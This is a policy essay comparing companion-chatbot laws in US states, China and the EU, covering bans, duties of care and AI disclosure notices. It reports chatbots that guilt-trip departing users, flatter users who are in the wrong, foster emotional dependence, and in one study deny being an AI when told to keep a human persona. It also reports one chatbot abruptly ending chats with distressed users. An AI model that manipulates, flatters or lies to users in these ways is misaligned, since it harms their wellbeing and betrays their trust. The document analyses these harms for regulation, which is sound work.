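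Washington's flexibility leaves a gap in coverage. Its rules on manipulation apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors. Bot Mutiny's *Washington Will Bar AI Companion Bots From Guilt-Tripping Kids* (2026) points out that the law does not require an age check. A company that avoids learning its users' ages can escape most of these duties, but in New York it would have to restrict its chatbot for everyone.

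### Connecticut's abandoned test and its final law

An earlier, stricter version of Connecticut's SB 5 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" any of a list of harms (DLA Piper, *Unpacking SB5*, 2026). These included romantic interaction, encouraging self-harm, and putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety.

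A test based on what a chatbot can do doesn't measure how often it does it. Almost any language model can produce almost any sentence if a user pushes it hard enough, and its developer can foresee this. The company in the example would therefore have broken the rule before its chatbot made any pleas. The law firm DLA Piper concluded that the bill might effectively ban chatbots for minors, especially as its definition seemed to cover every general-purpose chatbot available to consumers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a similar bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because he feared that it might have that effect.

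Connecticut dropped the capability test before the bill became law in May 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, still describe Connecticut as using the test, but it does not appear in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The final law's definition is also narrower, covering only humanlike chatbots that can sustain a relationship.

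From January 2027, a company that knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor must have measures "that meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed conduct. The phrase "reason to believe" closes some of Washington's gap, since a company cannot ignore a user who keeps mentioning her ninth-grade teacher. But the companion provisions do not define "industry standards". If the phrase means whatever most companies do, the standard could be low, since De Freitas's audit found that manipulative farewells were common on several leading apps.

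Connecticut's list of manipulative techniques closely follows Washington's, but it requires that a technique be one "that is intended to extend interaction". This again raises the problem of proving intent when no person wrote the chatbot's plea. Washington's general definition depends on what a technique causes, although some of its examples also refer to what a statement is "designed" to do.

The final Connecticut text also dropped the clause on validation, which came closest to covering the sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues measured. The ban on "excessively praising" a minor does not replace it, because a chatbot can endorse what a user did to somebody else without praising the user. Some of Connecticut's wording is also vague. FPF's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the law does not define "inappropriate emotional dependence".

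### How the twelve state laws differ

Tobey and colleagues counted twelve state companion laws in September 2026. For New York, they counted the 2025 law because Hochul had not yet signed S9051B. All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm, but the laws vary more in scope.

| Question | Most of the twelve | Exceptions |
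|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots are covered? | Humanlike ones that sustain a relationship over several conversations | Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation |
| Are business tools or narrow functions exempt? | Yes | Hawaii has no such exemption |
| Are there stricter rules for minors? | Yes | Rhode Island and New York's 2025 law have none |
| When do the rules for minors apply? | When the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor | Colorado requires reasonable efforts to estimate age; Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk of access to sexual content |

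Stricter rules for minors do not always cover manipulation. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns that a company complying with California's 2025 law may still break Washington's or Oregon's, because California's has no similar prohibitions on manipulative engagement. California has since barred emotionally manipulative behaviour towards children, in a package of laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. The package also requires companies to assess risks and submit to independent audits. It limits chatbot sessions too, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

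A company that operates nationally may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere. If it does, the wording of New York's twelve clauses will affect many people outside New York.

### Which behaviours are worth banning outright

An outright ban makes sense for a behaviour that an inspector can recognise in a transcript and that users would hardly miss. There should also be good evidence that the behaviour harms users, unless the harm is obvious.

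Chatbot replies that meet a goodbye with guilt-tripping, distress or attempts to restrain the user fit this standard best. De Freitas showed that such replies delay users' departure, and Flourish operated without them. The evidence comes from adults, but it would be odd to give children less protection for that reason. The CDT report objects to playing on users' emotions in any setting.

Luria, who co-wrote that report, goes further in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*. She wants designers to give up humanlike touches in general, even a well-timed "hmm" or a remark about how much the chatbot enjoys talking to someone. That is sensible advice, but the measured effects do not yet support making it law. In the experiments by Fang, Cheng and their colleagues, more humanlike chatbots did not consistently do more harm. New York's clauses (a) to (c) therefore rest mainly on caution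 about children.

Encouraging a child to hide the chats or avoid other people is also worth banning, although researchers have not measured how often it happens. The ban would need careful drafting, because a child with a violent parent may be safer if that parent does not see the conversation. New York's reference to help from "appropriate adults" allows for this better than Washington's reference to parents, but New York's ban on encouraging secrecy about the chats could still stop a chatbot from advising such a child to keep them private. Romantic role-play with minors and pleas for money to keep a relationship going are similarly easy to recognise, and banning them would not deprive children of anything valuable.

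Sycophancy is harmful enough to regulate, but a ban on individual sycophantic replies would be hard to enforce. "You were right to be angry" may be flattery or good advice, and an inspector often cannot tell which without knowing what happened. Sycophancy appears as a pattern across many conversations, so a regulator would do better to measure how often a model sides with users who are in the wrong.

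The existing lists may not cover the most effective tactic in De Freitas's experiments, the fear-of-missing-out hook, which involves no guilt and no claim to a relationship. Washington's list might cover it as a statement meant to discourage breaks. In New York, a version such as "One more thing before you go" would probably fall outside all twelve clauses. The attorney general could not easily add it, because clause (h) allows only additions that simulate companionship or deceive minors. New York may soon bar a teenager's chatbot from saying what it thinks of a novel while still allowing it to use this tactic to keep her online.

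A better rule would bar chatbots from using guilt, distress or a teaser to delay a user who has said goodbye. This is narrow enough for a company to train and test for, and it covers teasers as well as emotional appeals. It needs one exception, because "goodbye" sometimes means that a person is thinking of suicide. A chatbot that recognises this should be free to keep them talking while it directs them to help.

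## Would a general duty work better than a list, and should it cover adults?

Even a well-drafted ban covers only the tactics its drafters thought of. A legislature could instead impose a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to users. Companies would then have to look for harmful tactics in their own products, including ones legislators didn't anticipate.

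### What a list leaves out

Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, make a detailed case for such a duty. They compare the 2025 companion laws of New York and California with an Australian industry code and OpenAI's own safety policies. The Australian code carries penalties of up to A$49.9 million and requires companies to assess risks in writing, but it mainly concerns pornography, violence and self-harm material and has few measures on unhealthy relationships with chatbots. OpenAI's policies cover emotional reliance in more detail, but no outsider can enforce them.

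Fraser and colleagues also think regulators' idea of vulnerability is too narrow. Legislators tend to single out children and people who mention suicide, but anyone can become vulnerable in the wrong circumstances. A 45-year-old whose marriage has just ended may be easier to manipulate than many teenagers, yet a rule based on age would not cover him.

Fraser and colleagues are mainly concerned about the company's power. The company decides how a companion chatbot behaves, what it remembers, what it costs and whether it continues to exist. When OpenAI and Replika toned down their chatbots' emotional behaviour, some users reported a sense of loss. A list of forbidden phrases cannot deal with this, because a company can hurt users without its chatbot saying anything objectionable. Fraser and colleagues point out that many areas of law place obligations on powerful parties who benefit from other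 people's reliance, and they want the same for companies that sell artificial friendship.

They did not examine the newer laws in Washington, Connecticut and New York, which ban guilt trips and similar behaviour towards minors. Lists are therefore broader than they were in 2025. The criticism still holds for adults, because those bans give almost no protection to a user who has proved she is an adult.

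### Care, loyalty and what "reasonable" means

Under a duty of care, a company is at fault if it could have foreseen a harm and did not take reasonable steps against it. What is reasonable depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and on what it would cost to prevent. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if

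B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a notification seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year, a court values each harm at $500,000, and the app has a million users. The expected loss is $5 million a year. If the company could prevent it for $1 million, it should.

Nobody can estimate P, the probability of harm, for most chatbot designs, because experiments have been too short and too small to measure rare harms. This is a serious weakness in the duty, but the duty also gives companies a reason to estimate P themselves. They hold the usage data, and a company that had never looked at it would struggle to show that it had been careful.

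A duty of loyalty forbids a company to put its own interests above the user's, whereas a duty of care deals with carelessness. A doctor who prescribes a suitable drug because the manufacturer pays him has been disloyal even if the patient recovers. A duty of loyalty therefore avoids the requirement to prove injury, which is what makes it so hard to apply the AI Act or the FTC's unfairness test to a manipulative goodbye. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* describes proposals to use this duty against chatbots that create emotional dependence through sycophancy or "love bombing" (overwhelming someone with affection).

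Fraser and colleagues would require companies both to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. A strict version of the second duty would be unworkable, because every request to subscribe serves the company. Trustees owe loyalty too, but they can charge a fee that everyone has agreed to, and a chatbot company could likewise charge openly for its product. But it could not have the chatbot tell a devoted user that she will lose her companion's love unless she upgrades.

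### Who sends the first message of the day?

Most chatbots wait for the user to start, but some companion apps get in touch first. When SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested Character.AI, it sent reminder emails and follow-up messages after a period of inactivity. The two groups were especially concerned about these messages when a user had disclosed something that made them vulnerable.

Suppose a company wants its companion chatbot to greet users at eight each morning with "I missed you! Did you sleep well?" Under a list, whether this is allowed depends on the user's age and the exact words. Washington bars companies from prompting minors to return for companionship or emotional support, which probably covers the greeting. Saying "I missed you" to a minor would clearly breach New York's law. Neither state's list would stop the company from sending the greeting to an adult who had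 passed an age check. The company could instead send "Your morning story is ready", which might satisfy both laws and bring back just as many teenagers.

Details in a definition can cause the same problem. Virginia's bill HB 635 included "asking unprompted questions" in its description of a companion chatbot, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the state legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). A company might have argued that the bill didn't cover its chatbot because the chatbot always opened with a statement rather than a question.

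Under a duty of care, the company would have to find out what the greeting does to people. It could withhold the greeting from a random group of users for three months and compare their sleep, time on the app and dependence with everyone else's. If the greeting made people more dependent, the company might let users choose whether to receive it, drop "I missed you", and stop messaging users who had said they wanted to cut down on using the app. If the greeting did no harm, the company could keep it. Ending the messages abruptly could itself be careless if the recipient was an isolated man who had asked for a morning check-in.

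Under a duty of loyalty, whether the greeting was a breach would depend on why the company chose it. If the company tried ten versions and kept the one that brought the most people back, even though its own surveys showed that those people wanted fewer messages, that would be a breach even if no one could show an injury.

A lawyer could work out in an afternoon whether a chatbot complies with a list. Deciding whether it meets a duty of care might take months of research, and two conscientious companies could reach different answers.

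### Uncertainty, over-caution and the courts

The main objection to a general duty is that it is unpredictable. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the think tank ITIF, argues that duties of care and loyalty are too vague to comply with and would lead to expensive, frivolous lawsuits. To avoid being sued, companies might make it harder for minors, and possibly everyone, to get useful information about mental health, eating disorders or sexuality.

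The danger that companies will block whole topics is greatest if "harm" can include information that someone finds upsetting. A duty limited to how a product influences and retains its users would give companies less reason to do this. They might still be too cautious about suicide, where a lawsuit is most likely. In tests by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, Snapchat's My AI reliably referred distressed users to outside help, but it sometimes ended the conversation abruptly even though the user was upset. A legislature could reduce this risk by stating that cutting off someone in distress can also breach the duty.

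Courts would also have to settle the meaning of a general duty one case at a time, usually after somebody had suffered harm and often after the company had replaced the product. JCOTS notes that terms such as "reasonable efforts" in existing state laws remain unclear, partly because no agency with technical expertise can issue rules to explain them. A general duty would work better with a regulator that could publish guidance.

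Too much guidance can turn the duty back into a list. Fraser and colleagues say this happened in Britain, where a plan for a broad duty of care on online platforms became a set of fairly specific rules that protect platforms from liability if they follow them. For chatbots, Fraser and colleagues would keep specific rules for known dangers and have regulators and industry update the guidance together. Following the guidance would not automatically prove that a company had met its duty. Courts could limit the duty using familiar ideas such as reasonableness and unconscionability, the doctrine against exploiting another person's weakness.

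This plan would always leave companies with some uncertainty, because otherwise they would have no reason to look beyond the checklist. But Fraser and colleagues leave the details for later work and give no example of a country where such a duty has made chatbots safer.

Virginia's SB 796, another bill that JCOTS reviewed, was a narrower compromise. Companies with at least 500,000 monthly users would have had to identify users of any age who were becoming emotionally dependent and take steps to reduce the risk. The bill specified one harm and let companies choose how to address it. But companies would have had to monitor intimate conversations for signs of dependence, which many users would resent.

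### Four sets of advice on whom to protect

JCOTS recommends protecting users of every age, on six principles:

- reduce extreme harms for all users;
- regulate design features and not content;
- require transparency and accountability;
- give users choices;
- review the law's effects after it passes;
- involve the communities it affects.

In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, Oduro (2026) also wants protection for every age group. Oduro is a policy manager at Data & Society, a research organisation that has spent over a year interviewing chatbot users, therapists and engineers. Its researchers found that chatbots can mimic intimacy or escalate distress whatever the user's age.

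| Question | JCOTS | SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC | Oduro | Ambrose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots? | All, with exemptions for products that prove low-risk or limit their design | Companions, with stricter rules for the more immersive ones | All that people use for support | Separate rules for companions and general-purpose chatbots |
| Which users? | Everyone, with extra limits for minors | All consumers, with most attention to minors | Everyone | Children, mainly through their parents |
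| Main method | Restrictive default settings that users can change | Bans on addictive design, and liability without proof of fault | Bans and limits on designs that foster dependence | Parental controls, industry standards and targeted safeguards |
| Age checks | No particular method | Strong checks based on ID | No recommendation | No checks for all users; parents can set a "child flag" on a device |
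| Sycophancy | Limit it by default | A cause of dependence, with no separate rule | Treat it as a safety failure when it reinforces harmful beliefs | Do not make it a scapegoat |

The four have more in common than the table shows. All want rules for chatbots that pose as therapists or other licensed professionals, though Ambrose would let a chatbot do such work if it met professional standards. JCOTS, Oduro and Ambrose recommend crisis procedures for users who mention suicide or self-harm. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC criticised a Character.AI "therapist" for failing to refer such a user to emergency help.

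The sharpest conflict is over age checks. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC suggest using the EU's planned digital identity wallet, which could confirm a user's age while protecting privacy. Ambrose objects that ID checks exclude adults without documents and make people reveal who they are. The child flag avoids both problems, but it protects only children whose parents switch it on. Rules that apply to everyone make the dispute less important, because a company doesn't need to know users' ages to let them leave without trying to make them feel guilty.

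JCOTS and Ambrose also disagree about whether general-purpose chatbots belong under the same rules as companions. JCOTS cites a British survey in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship, so a law limited to companions would miss most of this use. But it also cites a test with simulated teenage emergencies, in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companions only 22.2%. Companions may well need stricter treatment, as SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC recommend. A duty of care can cover both kinds of product while requiring more precautions for the riskier one.

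The evidence favours JCOTS and Oduro's view that the law should cover adults. JCOTS found documented harms among both adults and minors. It also describes an experiment on a representative sample of 3,000 people, in which talking to a sycophantic chatbot made later conversations with humans feel like more effort. Most experiments on manipulation and flattery recruited adults, so a law that covers only minors protects the group researchers have studied least. Developmental psychology may justify extra safeguards for children, but it doesn't justify leaving adults unprotected.

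### China's rules for users of every age

China has a national regime that covers adults. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and that provide continuous emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration's December 2025 draft (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) was broader, covering emotional interaction whether or not it was continuous. Customer service, educational and work tools are exempt unless they involve continuous emotional interaction.

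The main duties on emotional dependence, as translated in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), from the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, combine a list with something closer to a general duty:

- **Article 8** bans excessive catering to users that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It separately bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests.
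- **Article 10** forbids providers to make dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. They must also be able to warn users about over-dependence and guide them on emotional boundaries.
- **Article 18** requires a prominent reminder that the content comes from an AI when a provider finds signs of over-dependence, and a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use.
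- **Article 19** requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and bars the provider from obstructing this by continuing the conversation.

Under Article 19, a companion that answers an adult's goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" would probably break the rules, even without proof of injury. Article 8 is less clear. In the Japanese translation, a provider seems to breach the rule on catering to users only if it also damages their real relationships. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026) treats that damage as a separate violation. On the narrower reading, from the Japanese translation, a chatbot could make users dependent without breaching Article 8, as long as it didn't damage their real relationships.

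Minors face stricter rules and may not have virtual partners or relatives, while older people get extra support. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the use of a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable and propose also considering users' mental state. Their criticism is similar to Fraser and colleagues' complaint about Western laws, but a provider would have to learn a good deal about someone's mental health to apply their proposal.

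The first results support the warning about over-caution. The Measures do not ban companions for adults, but Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, announced in early July that they would shut down user-made personas around the day the rules took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so on 30 June. Just Security reports that users had about ten days' notice. Some mourned a persona they had modelled on a dead relative or partner and trained for years. Others were angry at losing a companion they saw as a lover. Some parents of young children were relieved.

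Just Security attributes the shutdowns to companies trying to comply with a rule whose key term, "sustained emotional interaction", is unclear. That is plausible, but the companies had other options. ByteDance redirected users from its Doubao service to its companion app, Maoxiang, so it evidently thought companionship could still be lawful. Smaller apps also kept running. A company facing only an occasional lawsuit might have acted less abruptly than one facing Chinese regulators, who can order a service to stop.

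The shutdowns also show the power that worries Fraser and colleagues. They want companies to introduce restrictions gradually and with adequate notice, because sudden changes can themselves hurt users. Article 20 of the Measures requires advance notice when a service ends but does not specify how much. A good duty of care would cover how a company withdraws a companion as well as how it runs one.

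Other governments should be careful about what they copy, because Article 8 also forbids content that harms the nation's honour or conflicts with "socialist core values". Those bans are not needed to regulate emotional dependence.

### Is it paternalistic to protect adults?

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. 辛 (2026) uses this idea in *价值嵌入与程序防御* to compare the American and Chinese approaches. In 辛's account, American legislators let users decide how intimate to be with an AI and bear the consequences, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. China's draft rules instead treated users as vulnerable and sought to protect them more fully.

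Adults who want companion chatbots have good reason to object to being treated as patients. Fraser and colleagues find little support for the stereotype that users are socially deficient. Loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use, most users know that the companion is not a person, and companions often supplement human relationships. The word "dependence" is also awkward, since people rely on their spouses without anyone calling it a disorder. Ambrose adds that one-sided attachments, such as a fan's devotion to Taylor Swift, are not harmful in themselves.

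Many of the proposed rules do not override a user's choice. A ban on guilt trips, for example, helps people leave when they want to. A man who falls in love with his companion chatbot has not agreed to let the company use his feelings to sell him upgrades. Limits on sycophancy also protect the person a user is quarrelling with, who never chose to use the chatbot.

The charge of paternalism is much stronger against a rule that stops an informed adult from having a companion that says it loves him. Such a rule would take away something he values, and the experiments do not show that humanlike chatbots are generally worse for people. JCOTS would let him have such a companion, but only after he creates an account and turns the feature on. That is far milder than a ban, but JCOTS's suggested default would avoid personal pronouns and simulated empathy. People who wanted ordinary warmth would therefore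 have to register for it, and some would rather not leave a record of that request.

A few adults may want a companion that begs them to stay, perhaps as part of a story. The law could allow this if the user has asked for it and can stop it at any time with a plain instruction.

The phrase "best interests" in Fraser and colleagues' proposed duty carries a similar risk, because a court might decide that a widower would be better off joining a club than talking to a chatbot every evening. A legislature could avoid this by forbidding companies to use people's attachment against their stated wishes. The widower could keep his evening conversations, and the company would have to respect his decision if he wanted fewer.

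## Does telling users that they are talking to an AI protect them?

Requiring a notice that a chatbot is not human interferes with adults less than a ban would, because they can still use the chatbot as before. It also costs the company very little. These two advantages may explain why such notices are so commonly required for companion chatbots. All twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require one in some form, and so does the EU's AI Act.

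### Four versions of the rule

The laws differ on when the notice must appear and how often the company must repeat it. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) contain the text of those states' laws, and Bot Mutiny summarises Washington's. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what the Commission expects of companies under Article 50 of the AI Act.

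| Rule | In force | First notice | Reminders | Claims to be human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | Since November 2025 | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day | Every three hours of continuing use | No separate rule |
| California's SB 243 | Already in force | Only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human; always for known minors | Every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | No separate rule |
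| Washington's HB 2225 | From 1 January 2027 | At the start of every interaction | Every three hours, or every hour for known minors and products aimed at minors | The company must prevent them, whatever the user's age |
| Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act | Since 2 August 2026 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious that the system is an AI | No fixed interval, but the guidelines expect them for companions and distressed users | The guidelines require the system to disclose that it is an AI when asked |

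Under California's test, an app that is plainly presented as an AI may not have to notify its adult users that they are talking to one. An earlier draft, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, would have required notifying every user at the start of each interaction and every three hours after that.

The EU's exception for obvious cases could have left a similar gap. *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) reported an argument that ChatGPT might be exempt because everyone knows it is an AI. In its guidelines, the Commission has since interpreted the exception much more narrowly. A company cannot use it if the general public, including children and people who know little about AI, can use its product. Neither a line in the terms and conditions nor calling the chatbot an "assistant" counts as notice. The guidelines do not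 bind courts, but a company that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Reminders every three hours will reach few people. The heaviest ChatGPT user in Fang and colleagues' experiment averaged only 28 minutes a day. Some people talk to companion chatbots for much longer, but the American rules require reminders at intervals within a continuing interaction, so somebody who chats for twenty minutes at a time, all day long, might see only the notice at the start.

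### Correcting a false belief

A notice is most useful to someone who would otherwise think they were talking to a person. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested this by deceiving some participants. German university students spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner they could not see. The partner's answers came from either a person or a language model, and the researchers separately varied whether they told participants that the partner was a human or an AI.

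Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their partner on a nine-point scale. The AI label lowered the average rating slightly, from 4.17 among those who believed their partner was human to 3.72 among those who believed it was an AI. But participants who correctly believed that their partner was an AI still felt about one point closer to it at the end than at the beginning.

The participants were healthy young adults who each had one short exchange, and the researchers had excluded anyone with mental health problems. The AI's answers came from a model Google offered in early 2024. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the isolated users legislators worry about most, although it shows that a false belief can matter and that a notice can correct it.

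Such false beliefs will probably become more common as AI agents start to make bookings and negotiate purchases for their users. The person at the other end never chose to use a chatbot. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. Children may also be more easily confused. The Washington State Legislature gave this as a reason for its bill in an earlier version, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026). The labelling experiments, however, have tested adults.

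### When users already know

Most people who use a chatbot know what it is, and the standard notice seems to do almost nothing for them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Opinions moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in one group, which saw no label, and by 13.1 points in another, which saw an AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points between these groups.

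People noticed the label, and 97.8% of the second group remembered it, but it gave them no new information. At least 98% of each group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one. The earlier experiment on written policy messages, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had a similar result, even though 94.6% of the participants who saw a label believed it.

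A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. This suggests that a notice can weaken a chatbot's influence if it contains information people did not already have. The effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and it depends on companies describing their instructions honestly.

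Flattery seems harder to counter with information. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Participants saw one of three banners, or none:

- **AI notice:** the chatbot is an AI, not a human.
- **Sycophancy warning:** it may also agree with users when they are wrong.
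- **Harm warning:** such agreement has been shown to damage relationships and well-being.

The AI notice had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their desire to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning reliably changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to apologise. The margins of error do not rule out a small benefit, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, in how right people felt.

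Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the warnings changed people's considered opinion of the chatbot without changing how it made them feel. Participants felt just as understood and cared for whether or not they saw a warning. People may also accept that flattery works on others while doubting that it works on themselves.

None of these experiments tested people who already loved a chatbot companion, so the evidence on them comes mainly from interviews and surveys. The chatbot users who spoke to Oduro's colleagues at Data & Society knew they were not talking to a human and found comfort in the conversations anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is a machine and will not judge them or gossip. If users already know they are talking to an AI, a notice cannot weaken their attachment by correcting a false belief.

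### Could reminders hurt lonely users?

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeated reminders could do harm, in an opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They fear that someone who feels supported only by a chatbot will feel even more alone when reminded that it is not human. Reminders might also strengthen people's attachment if they confide more in something they know to be a machine.

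They worry most about suicidal users, who might come to see death as a way of joining the companion. They mention a young person whose final message expressed such a wish, but the message does not show that a reminder played any part. They argue from earlier research and did not test reminders themselves.

Some evidence suggests that knowing a partner is an AI need not take away the comfort of talking to it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes earlier research in which people benefited from talking about their emotions for 25 minutes, whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. But they held that belief from the start, and a notice that interrupts someone in despair could affect them very differently.

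Legislators have required repeated reminders without good evidence that they help people who already know they are talking to an AI, and there is a plausible argument that the reminders hurt a few people. Companies could learn more by randomly varying the timing of reminders in ordinary conversations and later asking users how they felt, though they could not ethically run the same experiment on people in crisis.

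### Should the notice appear at emotional moments?

Several proposals would trigger reminders based on the content of the conversation rather than the time elapsed. Oduro wants disclosures during emotionally heavy exchanges, and Frei and Sparzynski suggest that legislators consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. In its guidelines, the European Commission also expects reminders where users may be distressed or becoming dependent, and China already requires them when a provider finds signs of over-dependence.

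Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder is most dangerous at exactly these moments. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle the disagreement. The notice's content may matter as much as its timing. Oduro's version would describe the chatbot's limitations, its mental health risks and the signs of dependence, which could be more useful to a distressed person than hearing again that it is not human. If someone may be suicidal, the chatbot should direct them to human help first.

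A company would also have to recognise when an exchange is emotional. OpenAI's classifiers show that this is technically possible, but any classifier will sometimes interrupt people who are writing a sad story or miss people who hide their distress.

### Notices that the feelings are simulated

A user can know that a chatbot is a machine and still believe that it loves her. The woman who took Claude's acknowledgement for a confession knew that Claude was an AI, so the standard notice would not have addressed her mistake. North Carolina's proposed SB 624, which Frei and Sparzynski recommend as a model, would require companies that offer companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is a statistical model that does not experience emotions such as love or lust, and would require users to acknowledge that they understood this.

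No one appears to have tested such a notice directly. It might work better than an AI label because it contradicts something some users believe. It might also fail as the sycophancy warnings did, if people agree that the affection is simulated but respond to it as before.

The wording of the disclosure also needs care. A company may not be able to settle every question about machine minds, but it can truthfully say that its chatbot produces affectionate language because of how the company trained and instructed it. This notice would still look absurd next to a chatbot message that says "I need you". If legislators think such messages mislead people, they can restrict them directly.

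### Truthful answers and warnings about dependence

The case for requiring a chatbot to answer truthfully when a user asks whether it is human is stronger. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), researchers told three leading models to keep up a human persona, and none said it was an AI when asked. Their makers have since released newer models, but the experiment shows why a company should not be able to instruct a chatbot to lie about being an AI.

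*Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes a rule that would leave role-play largely intact. A chatbot asked "Are you a human?" would have to say that it is an AI, but it could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" because it can be both an AI and a girlfriend within the role-play. Utah already has a similar requirement for mental health chatbots. Users would get an answer when they have doubts, and nobody else would be interrupted, but the rule would not help people who never think to ask. Washington bans chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, which may still allow evasive answers such as "What do you think?", so a rule should require a plain answer.

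The evidence for warnings about dependence is weaker. New York's *Assembly Bill A9317* (2025) would require companion chatbot companies to warn users that their products can foster dependency and carry a psychological risk. The closest evidence is from Ibrahim and colleagues, whose harm warning made people slightly less inclined to return to the chatbot. That effect could reduce dependence a little if it lasted, but they measured only intentions after one conversation. The bill would put the warning on the website that hosts the chatbot, where regular users of an app might never see it.

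### What is a notice worth?

An AI notice alone protects people who don't realize they are talking to an AI, but almost no one else. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels can give a false sense of protection. Requiring a notice may also lead a legislature to believe it has dealt with manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes California's SB 243 as more limited and more focused on disclosure than the Oregon and Washington laws. SB 243 gives adults who know their companion is an AI very little protection against guilt-tripping.

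A notice should at least not excuse a company from its other legal duties. Under the AI Act, complying with Article 50 does not show that a system is lawful in other respects, and SB 243 likewise leaves duties under other laws in place. Any new notice rule should include a similar provision.

One clear notice at the start and a truthful answer whenever someone asks are worth including in a wider set of rules, because they are easy to provide and prevent outright deception. Reminders at timed intervals are harder to justify for adults until someone has tested them. Rules about the chatbot's behaviour are likely to do more for people who are already attached. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users, and found that the relationship-seeking versions increased every measure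 of attachment, including how sad people felt when conversations ended. A company can change that behaviour directly, whatever its users believe about the chatbot.

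## What should a chatbot disclose about how its answers are put together?

Knowing that a chatbot is an AI does not help a user work out why it recommended one washing machine over another. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people resisted a persuasive chatbot much better once they saw its instructions, which they could not have guessed. Companies could disclose at least six things that go into an answer, including the chatbot's instructions.

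| What to disclose | Who knows it | Can the company state it truthfully? | What people could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The company and whoever paid | Yes, from contracts and billing records | Users can discount the advice; regulators can check the contracts |
| Selection and ranking | The company knows how its search system works, but not exactly why the model picked one result | In general terms, but rarely for a single answer | Users can ask for missing options; regulators can look for favouritism |
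| Sources | The company, from its logs | Yes for web pages the system fetched, but usually not for training text | Users can open the page; researchers can count which publishers dominate |
| Personal memory | The company, from its logs | Yes for which notes the model received, but not for how much they mattered | Users can correct or delete a note; regulators can look for exploitation |
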